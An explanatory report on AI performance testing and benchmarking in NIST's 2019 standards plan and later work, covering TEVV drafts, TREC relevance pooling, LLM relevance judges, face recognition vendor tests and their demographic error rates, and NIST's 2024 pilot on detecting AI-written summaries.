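# AI performance testing, benchmarking and reporting in NIST's 2019 standards plan

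## What did the 2019 plan ask for, and which standards followed?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, is the national measurement institute of the United States. It researches measurement, tests technology and helps industry write technical standards, but it is not a regulator. On 11 February 2019, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859, on American leadership in artificial intelligence, which made NIST responsible for planning how federal agencies should take part in developing AI standards and related tools. NIST submitted the plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), on 9 August, after a public request for information, a workshop and a round of comments on a draft.

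The plan advises federal agencies and does not bind companies. It covers which standards efforts are worth an agency's time and how deeply the agency should engage, from monitoring a committee's work to leading it. In the United States, private organisations write most technical standards, and firms adopt them voluntarily. Agencies are one of several groups on the committees. A standard gains legal or commercial force only if an agency later cites it in a regulation or a purchase contract.

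NIST divided AI standards into nine areas, including terminology, data, safety, risk management and trustworthiness. Another is "performance testing and reporting methodology", meaning how to test an AI system and how to publish the result. Much of the rest depends on this area, because NIST preferred standards that set a result for a product to reach over standards that prescribe its design, and a required result means little until people agree on how to measure it.

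### The vocabulary of testing

NIST used "standard" to mean a documentary standard, which is a document that sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for common use. The participants agree on it by consensus, and a recognised body approves it. A reference weight in a laboratory is a standard in another sense. The guidance that NIST publishes under its own name is also a standard in a loose sense, but NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a set of slides from March 2026, distinguishes such voluntary guidelines from standards.

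Suppose an office is choosing between spam filters from two firms. A benchmark could be a thousand old emails that people have already marked as spam or genuine, together with a rule for scoring a filter's answers. The metric is the quantity the test measures, such as the share of emails the filter sorts correctly. The evaluation protocol is everything else about how the test runs, including whether the filter sees the sender's address or only the text, whether it may first adapt to the office's own mail, and how the tester counts an email on which it gives no answer.

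Now the first firm reports 96% and the second 93%, but only the first let its filter see the addresses. The scores are not comparable, because the difference may come from the tests rather than the filters. The first firm's score is reproducible if another team following the same protocol also gets 96%, within the uncertainty the firm stated. Validity depends on what someone concludes from the score. A result of 96% on old office emails is fair evidence that the filter can sort old office emails, but rather poor evidence that it will protect a hospital from next year's fraud. Better record-keeping would not fix this, since two firms could run identical, perfectly repeatable tests and still learn little about the hospital.

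### Testing in the plan

In its 2019 table of progress, NIST marked performance testing as both "available" and "being developed". Seven other areas got both marks, and only trustworthiness got "being developed" alone. "Available" meant that standards bodies had approved some standards in the area, and "being developed" covered both unfinished standards and projects not yet begun, so an area with one old standard and twenty gaps would qualify for both marks. NIST also listed testing methodology among the fields where standards originally written for other technologies could apply to AI.

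NIST judged performance testing, metrics, data and terminology to be among the areas most ready for standards work. It expected testing standards to set the "rules of the game" from which new technology could start. It described safety, risk management and parts of trustworthiness as still in their formative stages and in need of research. These included several of the properties that people most wanted to test for, and testers with rules for scoring accuracy would still need a way to score safety.

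A footnote extends testing standards to three levels: the technology, the prototype and the operational AI system. For the spam filter, a technology test might run the sorting algorithm on stored emails. A prototype test would put a trial version into a mail program and check how it handles attachments and foreign languages. An operational test would study the filter in the office's live mail, with staff who overrule it and senders who try to evade it. Most benchmarks test the technology, although buyers mostly care about the operational system.

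Standards alone would not be enough, in NIST's view, and the plan lists related tools to complement them. Several concern testing:

- data sets in standard formats, with descriptions of what they hold, for training and testing systems;
- testing methodologies, which prescribe protocols and procedures;
- metrics, for accuracy and also for explainability, security, risk, uncertainty and the performance of hardware;
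- benchmarks, evaluations and challenge problems;
- testbeds, where researchers experiment on realistic systems with actual operational data;
- tools for accountability and auditing, which keep a record of events so that an examiner can compare what a system achieved with what its developers predicted.

NIST wanted testing methodologies that could check whether a product conforms to a standard, works with other products, resists attack or matches a human at the same task. It also wanted testing to continue after roll-out, with testers retesting a system whenever someone uses it outside its original purpose. NIST intended benchmarks both to drive innovation by setting developers a problem and to supply objective data on how the technology evolves. These two uses can conflict, because a firm that works hard at a published problem may get better at that problem and not at much else.

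NIST pointed to programmes it already ran as models for the future. These included the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation of search technology that it started in 1992, and its long-running face recognition tests. Its work on emergency response robots best shows how a tool can grow into a standard. NIST developed test methods and metrics so that buyers could compare the robots' measured abilities and developers could see what their machines could do. A committee of ASTM International, a private standards organisation, was turning those methods into standards, while a robot rescue competition used versions of them to challenge researchers. Another competition tested how well industrial robots adapt.

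NIST called these successes a strong foundation but "limited by being domain-specific". A course for rescue robots, for example, doesn't help test a program that reads medical scans. NIST wrote that a broader range of fields needed metrics, testing requirements, testbeds and benchmarks. The plan therefore included a recommendation to "spur benchmarking efforts" that assess the reliability, robustness and trustworthiness of AI systems. It said the benchmarks should be widely available, lead to best practices and improve evaluation methods. NIST suggested the Department of Commerce as the lead, and because NIST leads the department's work on the plan, the task fell to NIST. The plan set no deadline, budget or numerical target for this work.

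### What agencies did first

In a report accompanying its 2021 spending law, Congress asked for an account of progress. NIST delivered *A Report to Congress* on 1 March 2022, though it is sometimes dated to 2021 because of that law. Much of it concerns coordination. The government had appointed Elham Tabassi of NIST as federal AI standards coordinator and, in April 2021, had set up a working group of agencies. In response to a questionnaire, nearly all of those agencies said AI was relevant to their work, yet their direct participation in AI standards was "minimal". Some wanted to do more but lacked the resources.

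NIST's work on testing included new research on AI evaluation and a workshop in June 2021, where experts tried to identify the most pressing measurement needs and the gaps in current practice. The entries under the recommendation that includes benchmarking are mostly research institutes, grants, data work and workshops. These are groundwork for benchmarks and far from a broad supply of them, though perhaps no more could be expected two and a half years after the plan. Congress had meanwhile put part of the task into law through the defence authorisation act for 2021, which directed NIST to support standards for testing AI training data and applications for bias, and to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST released the framework in January 2023.

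### The specification for classification

The clearest adopted document on performance came from outside the US government. In October 2022, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which run a joint subcommittee on AI called SC 42, published *Assessment of machine learning classification performance*, numbered TS 4213. It specifies how to measure performance at classification, the task of sorting items into categories, as a spam filter does. ISO uses technical specifications (TS), a grade below full International Standards, for subjects still in technical development.

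A little arithmetic shows why a task this simple needs 33 pages. Suppose 100 of the thousand test emails are spam and 900 are genuine. Filter A catches 80 of the spam emails and wrongly blocks 20 genuine ones, so it sorts 80 + 880 = 960 emails correctly. Filter B catches only 60 spam emails but blocks no genuine ones, so it also sorts 60 + 900 = 960 correctly. Both have an accuracy of 96%, but A has higher recall, the share of spam that a filter catches (80% against 60%), and B has higher precision, the share of blocked emails that are spam (100% against 80%). Even a filter that blocks nothing has an accuracy of 90%. A firm that is free to choose its metric after seeing the results can therefore nearly always find a flattering one, and an agreed method of measurement leaves it less room to do so.

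The British Standards Institution lists the ISO/IEC specification as current but under review. Its intended successor, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), became a Draft International Standard on 29 May 2026. The new title adds regression (predicting a number), clustering (grouping similar items without preset categories) and recommendation (suggesting items to a user) to classification. ISO/IEC describes the draft as in its enquiry phase, when national members comment and vote. If they approve it, the method will become a full standard covering all four kinds of task.

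It would be a stretch to credit the 2019 plan with this, because SC 42 is an international committee that predates the plan by nearly two years. But NIST says it contributes to the 4213 project, as well as to a series on testing AI systems (42119) and a project on metrics for natural language processing, the handling of human language by computer. The plan recommended this kind of participation, and most agencies reported less of it in 2022.

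### From ready methods to frameworks

NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (NIST AI 100-5), published in July 2024, expands on the 2019 plan and sorts topics into three priority tiers. The top tier, "urgently needed and ready for standardization", includes methods and metrics for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), NIST's umbrella term for checking AI systems. Test data sets are one tier lower, among topics that need more scientific work, because people must agree on what to test and how before they can settle on standard test data. Since a benchmark consists largely of test data, standardized benchmarks were further off than standardized methods.

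NIST judged a topic ready if the science supported a standard on at least one part of it, so even the top ranking did not mean that all of TEVV was ready. The mature parts were general methods, such as showing that a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure, and practices for assessing bias. Red-teaming, where testers attack a system to find its faults, and measuring effects on people in realistic settings might need more study first. NIST AI 100-5 is a guidance document, not a standard. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) is the April 2025 reissue of that document, with minor editorial updates.

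In March 2025, NIST announced a pilot project to speed up the formal standards process. NIST writes thorough first drafts of standards, called "zero drafts", with public input and then hands them to a standards body. NIST's *Outline* (2025) describes the zero draft on TEVV. NIST intends to submit the finished text to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If SC 42 takes it up, NIST will have no more influence over the result than any other contributor.

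The outline defines evaluation broadly, as any documented judgement of how far a system meets a set of criteria. Testing is evaluation by a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. Verification checks a system against its specifications, and validation checks it against the needs of its intended use. For example, if a contract requires a spam filter to sort 95% of an agreed set of emails correctly, a filter that scores 96% passes verification on that requirement. It still fails validation if it then keeps hiding the office's invoices.

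The outline does not promise any particular test. NIST ruled out detailed recommendations on methods because the field is changing too fast, and moved its survey of methods into an appendix. This is a step back from the 2024 description of TEVV methods as ready, though the two positions are compatible because NIST had called only parts of the topic mature. NIST's reasons are hard to dismiss. Large models are difficult to test in the usual engineering way, part by part and then as a whole. Many findings will be probabilities instead of firm answers, and results go out of date as a system or its surroundings change. In 2019 NIST had warned that standards can hold a technology back if they come before people understand it well enough, and that they can also come too late, after established firms have built around something else.

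The project is meant to speed up the development of standards, but its progress has been slow. NIST (2025) invited comments on the TEVV outline until 12 September 2025. When NIST updated the project's page on 30 July 2026, TEVV still had only an outline, while the pilot's other topic, documentation of models and data sets, had reached a first public draft.

A week later a separate document appeared. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), numbered NIST AI 200-2, came out as an initial public draft on 7 August 2026, with comments open until 6 October. NIST had already cited a forthcoming publication under that number in 2024, as groundwork for testing standards. The name plays on the decathlon. An organisation puts its system through a set of "Events" and "Tools", and these yield data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. Marks (2026),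 in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages:

1. Articulate and organize: state the objectives and arrange the evaluation around them.
2. Define and construct: decide what to measure and build the assessment.
3. Apply and measure: run it and collect the data.
4. Synthesize and interrogate: interpret the results for the decision at hand.

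An office testing its spam filter this way might start with the objective "no lost invoices", choose to test the filter on stored emails and in a month's trial with staff, and then ask whether the evidence justifies switching it on for everyone. An office more worried about fraud than lost invoices would design a different test.

Marks, an adviser on risk and compliance, thinks this flexibility is the framework's chief merit. In his experience, organisations become good at proving that they completed an assessment and forget to ask whether it covered the right risk. He also points to the draft's use of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The 2019 plan left the same tension unresolved, between using benchmarks as goals and using them as yardsticks. But flexibility also makes results harder to compare. Two offices that each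 design their own assessment may both learn what they need and still have no way to tell whose filter is better. This kind of framework puts validity first, and comparable results would still need common test items and a common protocol. A further NIST draft, NIST AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), goes some way towards providing the protocol.

### Do the standards achieve anything?

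*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) found no formal or shared method for measuring how standards development affects innovation and trust, the two goals that policy documents most often give for it, so there is no agreed way to tell whether these drafts would do any good if they became standards. The paper is a contractor's report for NIST and does not necessarily reflect the institute's views. An advisory committee had urged NIST in February 2024 to develop objectives and metrics for the value of standards. Lane also notes that NIST acknowledged in 2024 that relatively few SC 42 projects had dealt with measurement, and that none addressed monitoring AI's effects on society after deployment.

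Lane proposes to begin with a theory of change, which is a written chain from inputs (experts' time, research) through activities and outputs (meetings, a published standard) to outcomes and goals, with something to measure at each link. It is hard to show that a standard caused an outcome. If spam filters improve after a committee publishes a standard, they may have improved because the models got better. An evaluator therefore needs measurements from before the standard and a comparison group that it did not affect, which is difficult to find when a standard is open to everyone and often arrives after the technology. Randomised trials can be very expensive, though studies that use existing data may be affordable, and Lane advises a feasibility study before either. She also wants evaluators to look for harm, since governments can use technical standards to shut foreign products out of a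 market. If few firms use a standard, the rest may not have heard of it or it may not suit their work, and publicity can fix only the first problem.

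## How does NIST make results comparable in search and face recognition?

NIST keeps conditions equal in different ways in TREC and in its face recognition tests. TREC teams run search systems on their own computers and send NIST the results to score. Face recognition developers give NIST their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have never seen.

### A year at TREC

Around 1990, search researchers had no good way to compare their systems. The largest test collection in common use held about 12,000 documents, and groups had no standard way to measure success, according to *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010). The first TREC, in 1992, supplied about 750,000 documents and a common scoring method.

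The method follows a design from experiments at Cranfield, in England, in the 1960s. A test collection has three parts: documents, topics (descriptions of what someone wants to find) and judgements of which documents are relevant to which topic. Voorhees, in *TREC*, sets out the yearly cycle at the conference, which she managed for many years:

1. NIST's assessors write the topics. One asked for modern cases of old-fashioned piracy, meaning the boarding or taking control of boats.
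2. NIST sends the topics to the teams. Each team's system ranks the documents, and the team returns its best 1,000 for every topic.
3. NIST merges the top results from the teams' lists into a pool, dropping duplicates.
4. The assessors read the documents in the pool and mark which ones are relevant.
5. NIST scores every list against the same judgements, and the teams meet to discuss what worked.

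Assessors judge relevance only after the teams submit their lists, so nobody can train a system on the judgements beforehand. The judgements depend on the assessor, and Voorhees stresses that searchers disagree about what makes a good result and that there is no single truth. A different assessor would mark some documents differently and change the scores, but the same judgements apply to every team. TREC scores are therefore better for comparing systems than for predicting how satisfied a particular user would be.

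The basic metrics are again precision and recall, with relevant documents in place of spam and retrieved documents in place of blocked emails. Neither depends on the order of the list, though people mostly read from the top. Average precision takes order into account by measuring the precision of the list down to each relevant document, adding these numbers up and dividing by the number of relevant documents that exist. A relevant document that the system missed adds zero to the sum.

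Suppose four relevant documents exist and a system finds three of them, at ranks 1, 3 and 6. Precision is 1/1 at the first, 2/3 at the second and 3/6 at the third, and the missed document counts as 0, so average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 1/2 + 0)/4, or about 0.54. If the same three documents appeared at ranks 8, 9 and 10, recall would still be 75%, but average precision would fall to about 0.16. Averaging these scores over all topics gives one number per system.

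Researchers can still use a test collection to measure progress after the conference ends. Rowe and colleagues report that Buckley, Singhal and Mitra ran systems from successive years on the original 1992 collection. Most had improved significantly by 1997, and the Buckley team's own system had gained an average of 20% to 25% a year. Because the test had not changed, the gains had to come from the systems.

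Voorhees insists that competitive benchmarking is not TREC's main purpose, and that experiments there sometimes fail. For example, one group's system at the first TREC handled documents of widely varying lengths poorly, so the group devised a formula, BM25, which scores a document by how often it contains the search terms and corrects for its length. BM25 appeared at the second TREC, and many other groups later adopted it.

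### The documents nobody judged

Assessors cannot read 750,000 documents for every topic, so NIST has them judge only a pool of the documents that the teams' systems ranked highest. Any document outside the pool counts as irrelevant. This does little harm if the teams have found nearly everything relevant, but it can penalise a new kind of system that finds relevant documents the earlier ones missed.

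Suppose the document at rank 2 in the list above was also relevant, but no earlier system had found it and no assessor had read it. There would then be five relevant documents, four of them at ranks 1, 2, 3 and 6. The true average precision would be (1 + 1 + 1 + 4/6 + 0)/5, or about 0.73, but the official score would still be 0.54.

The worry grew with neural search models, which learn from data how to match a query to a document. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) analysed systems submitted to a TREC track and found that neural models tended to place more relevant documents near the top than traditional systems did. A pool built from traditional systems alone could miss some of those documents.

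TREC assessors later tested the TREC-8 collection of 1999 by judging new pools, drawn from the results of three neural models and two BM25 baselines and from some original submissions that had not contributed to the first pools. According to *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022), the systems ranked almost identically under the old and the expanded judgements. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings and equals 1 when they match exactly, was above 0.99, so fewer than one pair of systems in 200 swapped places.

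This is strong evidence for TREC-8, but not for every pooled collection. The paper credits the result to deep pools from a diverse set of systems, including several effective searches that involved people. Such pools are expensive, and the result can't be assumed to hold for a cheaper collection built from a few similar systems.

### What TREC was worth

Lane found no shared method for measuring what standards achieve, but NIST had already paid for an attempt to measure what TREC achieved. Rowe and colleagues, working for the research institute RTI International, compared the programme's history from 1991 to 2009 with an imagined one in which TREC never existed. They asked search researchers how much value they had received, a survey technique called contingent valuation. The calculation is based on the 93 respondents in the United States, out of 404 people who replied.

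Discounted at 7% a year, the researchers' benefits came to $53.3 million against costs of $15.9 million, a ratio of 3.35. Rowe and colleagues then extrapolated to organisations that had not answered, which raised the benefits to $80.7 million and the ratio to 5.07. A 2016 NIST speech, *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) 25th Anniversary Symposium*, rounded these ratios to $3 to $5 of benefit for every dollar.

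The ratio doesn't count benefits to the public. Rowe and colleagues estimated separately that without TREC, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours on web searches between 1999 and 2009. That figure depends on the respondents' guess that TREC was responsible for 32% of the improvement in web search. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving research on search, but he told RTI that its influence on web search had weakened from the early 2000s, when its collections became smaller than those search companies were using. If so, TREC had less influence during most of the period the estimate covers.

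The lower ratio is more believable, but it still comes from people who had to imagine their field without a programme that nearly all of them had used. It is decent evidence that researchers valued TREC at well above its cost, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened without TREC, since companies or universities might have built their own large collections a few years later.

### Language models as judges

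Human judgement is the costly part of a test collection, and a large language model can judge a document's relevance to a topic in seconds. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) set out a spectrum of ways to divide the work between people and machines. By 2025 and 2026, the dispute had narrowed to whether machines could do all the judging.

There is good evidence for using language models to label documents, and *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reviews it. Thomas and colleagues found that language models labelled documents about as well as TREC's judges and much better than crowd workers. Upadhyay and colleagues built an open tool for this, UMBRELA, and compared its judgements with manual ones on a large scale. The two sets of judgements ranked search systems very similarly overall but agreed less on individual topics.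 A developer could therefore trust UMBRELA to pick the better of two systems but should be warier of using it to find out where a system fails.

*LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) argues that a language model judging which documents are relevant is doing the same job as a search system, so a high score may only show that the system agrees with the model. One team, WaterlooClarke, demonstrated the problem by using a language model's relevance judgements as the last step of its own ranking, explicitly to subvert this kind of scoring. A search system that was better than the language model judging it would also lose marks wherever the two disagreed.

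More recent studies mostly support a mixed approach. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) asked models to judge documents and highlight the relevant passages, because the human assessors of their Wikipedia-based collection had done the same. They concluded that models could greatly reduce the human work but could not replace the assessors. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* also describes earlier work on Portuguese collections in which model and human judgements ranked systems similarly on metrics that give more weight to the top of the list, but not on plain precision and recall over the first ten results. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examines the overrating of documents, which could distort the ranking if a judge overrated only some systems' documents, but not if it overrated every system's documents equally.

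For public benchmarks, the critics have the better argument, because teams know or can guess which model is used as the judge and can build their systems to score well with it. A more capable judge wouldn't solve this, because teams could use the same model in their search systems. For a company's internal testing, where nobody is competing, the savings may well be worth the risk.

### How NIST tests face recognition

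NIST began the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) in 2000. According to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms?*, NIST split the programme in two in 2023. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers identity, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers other image analysis, such as estimating a person's age. FRTE has two main tasks. One-to-one verification checks whether two photos show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone. One-to-many identification searches a database, called a gallery, for the person shown in a given photo.

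The face recognition tests use sequestered data, meaning photographs that the evaluator keeps secret. Developers who have the test images can train their software on them. The Identity and Data Sciences Laboratory (2022), an independent testing group in Maryland, compared this to knowing an exam's questions and answers in advance. TREC can avoid the problem by writing new topics every year, but NIST cannot easily collect photographs of millions of new faces, so developers have to send their software to NIST for testing.

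*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes how NIST tests face recognition software. A developer submits trained software that works with NIST's standard interface. NIST first runs it on a few sample images to check that it gives the same output as on the developer's machines, then times it, runs the full evaluation and publishes a report. The software may not learn from the test images or contact any outside server. If NIST catches an attempt to do either, it stops all of the submitting organisation's tests and deletes its reports.

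A developer may submit only once every four months. This limits NIST's computing costs. It also helps protect the test, because each published score reveals a little about the hidden images, and a developer with unlimited attempts could gradually tune its software to them. NIST publishes all the results under the organisation's name, so a developer cannot enter several versions and disclose only the best score. Because the images are secret, outsiders cannot rerun the test as they can with a TREC collection, and have to trust that NIST ran it properly.

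### Two errors and a threshold

Face recognition software turns each photo into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the software declares a match. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between photos of different people that produce a match. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between photos of the same person that fail to produce one. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate.

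Any developer could therefore get a low false non-match rate by setting the threshold very low. The scores don't reveal this, because each developer uses its own scale. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* shows one solution. For a test on airport photos, NIST sets a separate threshold for each algorithm so that all have an overall false match rate of one in 100,000, and then compares their false non-match rates.

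At that rate, a million comparisons between different people produce 10 false matches. If the rate is a hundred times higher for some group, the same number of comparisons produces 1,000. A single search can involve a million comparisons if the gallery holds a million people and the software checks them one by one.

The false match rate also depends on how pairs of different people are chosen. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) cites a government-funded study of one leading algorithm in which pairs matched by age, sex and race produced about a hundred times more false matches than random pairs, which can include people who are easy to tell apart, such as an old man and a young woman. Two laboratories could therefore use the same algorithm, photos and threshold and still report very different error rates, unless the evaluation protocol specifies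 how to pair the faces.

### The 2019 demographic study

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (NISTIR 8280) appeared in December 2019, four months after the standards plan. Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four government sources: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. The first three supplied mostly good portraits, but the border photos were poorer because officers took them quickly and in varying conditions.

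NIST kept each algorithm's threshold fixed and compared its error rates across groups. Many academic studies had instead adjusted the threshold until each group had the same false positive rate. That hides the difference in false positive rates that would occur in practice, since nearly all real systems use one threshold for everybody.

The rate of false positives, or wrong matches, often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rate of false negatives, or missed matches, mostly differed by a factor of less than 3. On the application photos, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, though several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces. On the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates. Women had more false positives than men, usually by a factor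 of 2 to 5. Children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults.

Some one-to-many algorithms, including some of the most accurate, had no detectable difference in false positives, so large differences were not inevitable. NIST did not investigate the causes but suggested training data as one possibility. The Chinese results fit that explanation but do not prove it.

The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that ratios make small errors look large. In its example, an algorithm's false match rate was ten times higher for black women than for white men, but still only 0.1%. The association also questions some of the data. One of the most accurate algorithms had a false match rate of about 1% for people from Somalia and 0.07% for people from neighbouring Ethiopia, a gap that might come from labelling errors or differences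 in how officials took the photos.

The point about ratios is fair, and the Maryland laboratory makes it too, but whether a false match rate of 0.1% is small depends on the number of comparisons. A million comparisons would produce 1,000 false matches. The association replies that many galleries are small, such as the 250 passengers on a flight. At one false match per 100,000 comparisons, a stranger would match one of those passengers about once in 400 searches, which may be tolerable. At a rate a hundred times higher, it would happen in more than one search in five. Testing can measure these rates, but neither NIST nor the laboratory knew of any agreed limit on how much they may differ between groups, and the laboratory argues that policymakers have to set one.

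### The results in 2026

NIST still updates the evaluations, and the latest results make it hard to name a single best algorithm. In August, *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported that leading algorithms now perform similarly on the older one-to-one tests, so developers compete more on difficult photos, demographic differences and operational performance. On 16 September, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) described the rise of TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, on the one-to-many leaderboard. Five days later, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that the leaders had changed on several one-to-one tests but the differences between demographic groups remained.

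Rankings are even less settled for age estimation. In FATE's results, the order of the algorithms changes with the weight given to each age group, the image resolution and the age limit a service must enforce, according to Singal's *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (2026). A shop checking whether customers are over 18 and a website screening out young children could reasonably buy different products based on the same test. NIST now requires new participants in the one-to-many evaluation to first reach a minimum accuracy on one-to-one verification, as Singal (2026) reported in October in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*.

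### Stored photographs and working systems

All of these tests use existing photographs. In the 2019 plan's terms, they test the technology rather than an operational system, such as an airport's, which includes cameras, queues and staff. The Maryland laboratory argues that such tests cannot show how a product will perform in a specific application. It compares them to timing two Formula 1 cars on a track, which is little help in judging a family car in town. The tests would miss a camera's repeated failure to find dark-skinned faces, for example, because the camera would produce no photos of them to score. The laboratory has an interest in this argument because it specialises in testing whole systems with volunteers, but it also has evidence. In a 2018 study of eleven commercial systems, its researchers traced much of the difference in performance between people to how well the cameras captured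 different skin tones.

SC Magazine's *Facial recognition tech questioned, defended at House committee hearing* reports a similar complaint about US border checks from Bennie Thompson, who chaired a House committee. The border agency advertised a match rate above 98%, but Thompson said the figure left out travellers whom the cameras failed to capture. If the cameras missed one traveller in ten and the system matched 98% of the rest, it would recognise only about 88% of all travellers. Thompson also understood that NIST had not tested the agency's current algorithm for the December 2019 report.

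NIST concedes much of this. In *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*, Romine told Congress in January 2020 that the evaluations measure core algorithmic capability and that many entries are prototypes. Grother and colleagues advise anyone who runs a system to measure the algorithm it uses on the images it actually processes. But they reject the idea that bad photography explains their results, because false positives differed between groups even on high-quality portraits. They add that standards for taking mugshots and similar portraits have made many real images resemble the test images. NIST tests harder conditions separately, and *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) includes crowded airports and video shot from more than 300 metres away.

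The industry's main answer is that people check the results. The Security Industry Association says that trained staff review matches wherever an error could have serious consequences. Romine reported that people and machines working together identified faces more accurately than either did alone, but that study used professional examiners and other specialists. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that human performance ranges from good to poor. The reviewer's skill matters most in police investigations, where the software may return, say, the 50 most similar faces for every search, even when the person is not in the gallery. The software's false positive rate is then irrelevant, and the outcome depends on the officer who looks through the 50 faces. NIST's algorithm tests do not cover the officer's performance.

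So the objection is right that a high NIST ranking doesn't prove a system works, but the ranking is still useful, because an algorithm that confuses two good portraits is unlikely to do better with bad ones. The Maryland laboratory itself recommends using NIST's results to choose a few vendors, then testing their complete systems with realistic photos, galleries and people. It also advises buyers to check that the version on sale is the one that was tested, since developers often update their algorithms.

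## Can the same method test generative AI?

NIST can score a ranked list by checking the documents against its assessors' judgements, and a face match by checking whether both photos show the same person. A written summary can't be checked against a single correct answer, because four people who summarise the same news stories will write four different texts, and all four may be good.

One approach measures how much a system's text overlaps with text written by a person. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts the words and short phrases the two texts share. Suppose a human-written summary contains the sentence "The council rejected the plan". A system that writes "The council approved the plan" matches four of the five words but reverses the meaning, while "Councillors voted the proposal down" is correct but shares only the word "the". Newer metrics use a language model to compare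 meanings. They handle synonyms better, but the score depends on how accurately that model compares meanings.

In its first evaluation of generative AI (systems that produce new text, images or other content), NIST tested whether software could tell an AI's summary from a person's. It mostly avoided judging quality, which has no answer key. The source of a summary does have one, because NIST knows where each text came from.

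### The 2024 text pilot

*2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, which NIST launched in April 2024 as a contest between two kinds of team. Generator teams received a topic and about 25 news articles, and their systems had to write a summary of at most 250 words without human help. Detector teams, which NIST calls "discriminators", received the summaries but not the articles. Their software scored each summary from 0 (human) to 1 (AI).

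The contest ran in rounds so that each side could respond to the other. At first, NIST tested the detectors on human summaries mixed with ones it had made using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now long out of date. Later rounds added the generator teams' summaries. The test set grew from 104 summaries to 530 and then 1,683, of which only 180 were human.

Although 172 organisations and other entities registered, only 14 organisations took part, forming six generator teams and eleven detector teams. The pilot received 48 generator submissions and 348 detector submissions; one of the detector submissions came from NIST. In the last round, one team made 92 of the 161 detector submissions, so the pilot tested fewer different approaches than the totals suggest.

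A generator did well when the detectors failed to recognize its summaries as machine-written, so its result depended on which detectors took part. It could also do well with dull summaries, or with false ones, since the pilot did not test whether the summaries were true.

### Why one metric was not enough

The main metric for detectors was AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of AI texts that a detector catches against the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging a text moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, with ties counting as half.

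If a detector scores two AI texts 0.9 and 0.6, and two human texts 0.7 and 0.2, the AI text scores higher in three of the four possible AI-human pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A detector that gives every AI text 0.02 and every human text 0.01 has a perfect AUC, but anyone who reads its scores as probabilities will conclude that people wrote everything. The Brier score catches this fault. It is the average squared distance between the detector's score and the right answer, which is 1 for an AI text and 0 for a human one. Iyer and colleagues split it in two:

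- BrierT is the average of (1 − score)² over the AI texts.
- BrierN is the average of score² over the human texts.

For the four texts above, BrierT is (0.1² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.085 and BrierN is (0.7² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.265. Zero is best for both. The overall Brier score normally gives the two equal weight, regardless of how many texts of each kind there are. Without equal weights, a detector could have done well on the final test set by giving every summary a 1. It would have been wrong about only 180 of the 1,683 texts, for an average error of 0.11, but with equal weights its Brier score is 0.5.

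Four submissions from the first round show how the metrics can disagree:

| Detector submission | Tested against | AUC | BrierT | BrierN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | GPT-4 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.051 |
| 10 | GPT-4 | 0.968 | 0.019 | 0.234 |
| 25 | GPT-4 | 0.987 | 0.158 | 0.014 |
| 15 | GPT-3.5 | 0.482 | 1.000 | near 0 |

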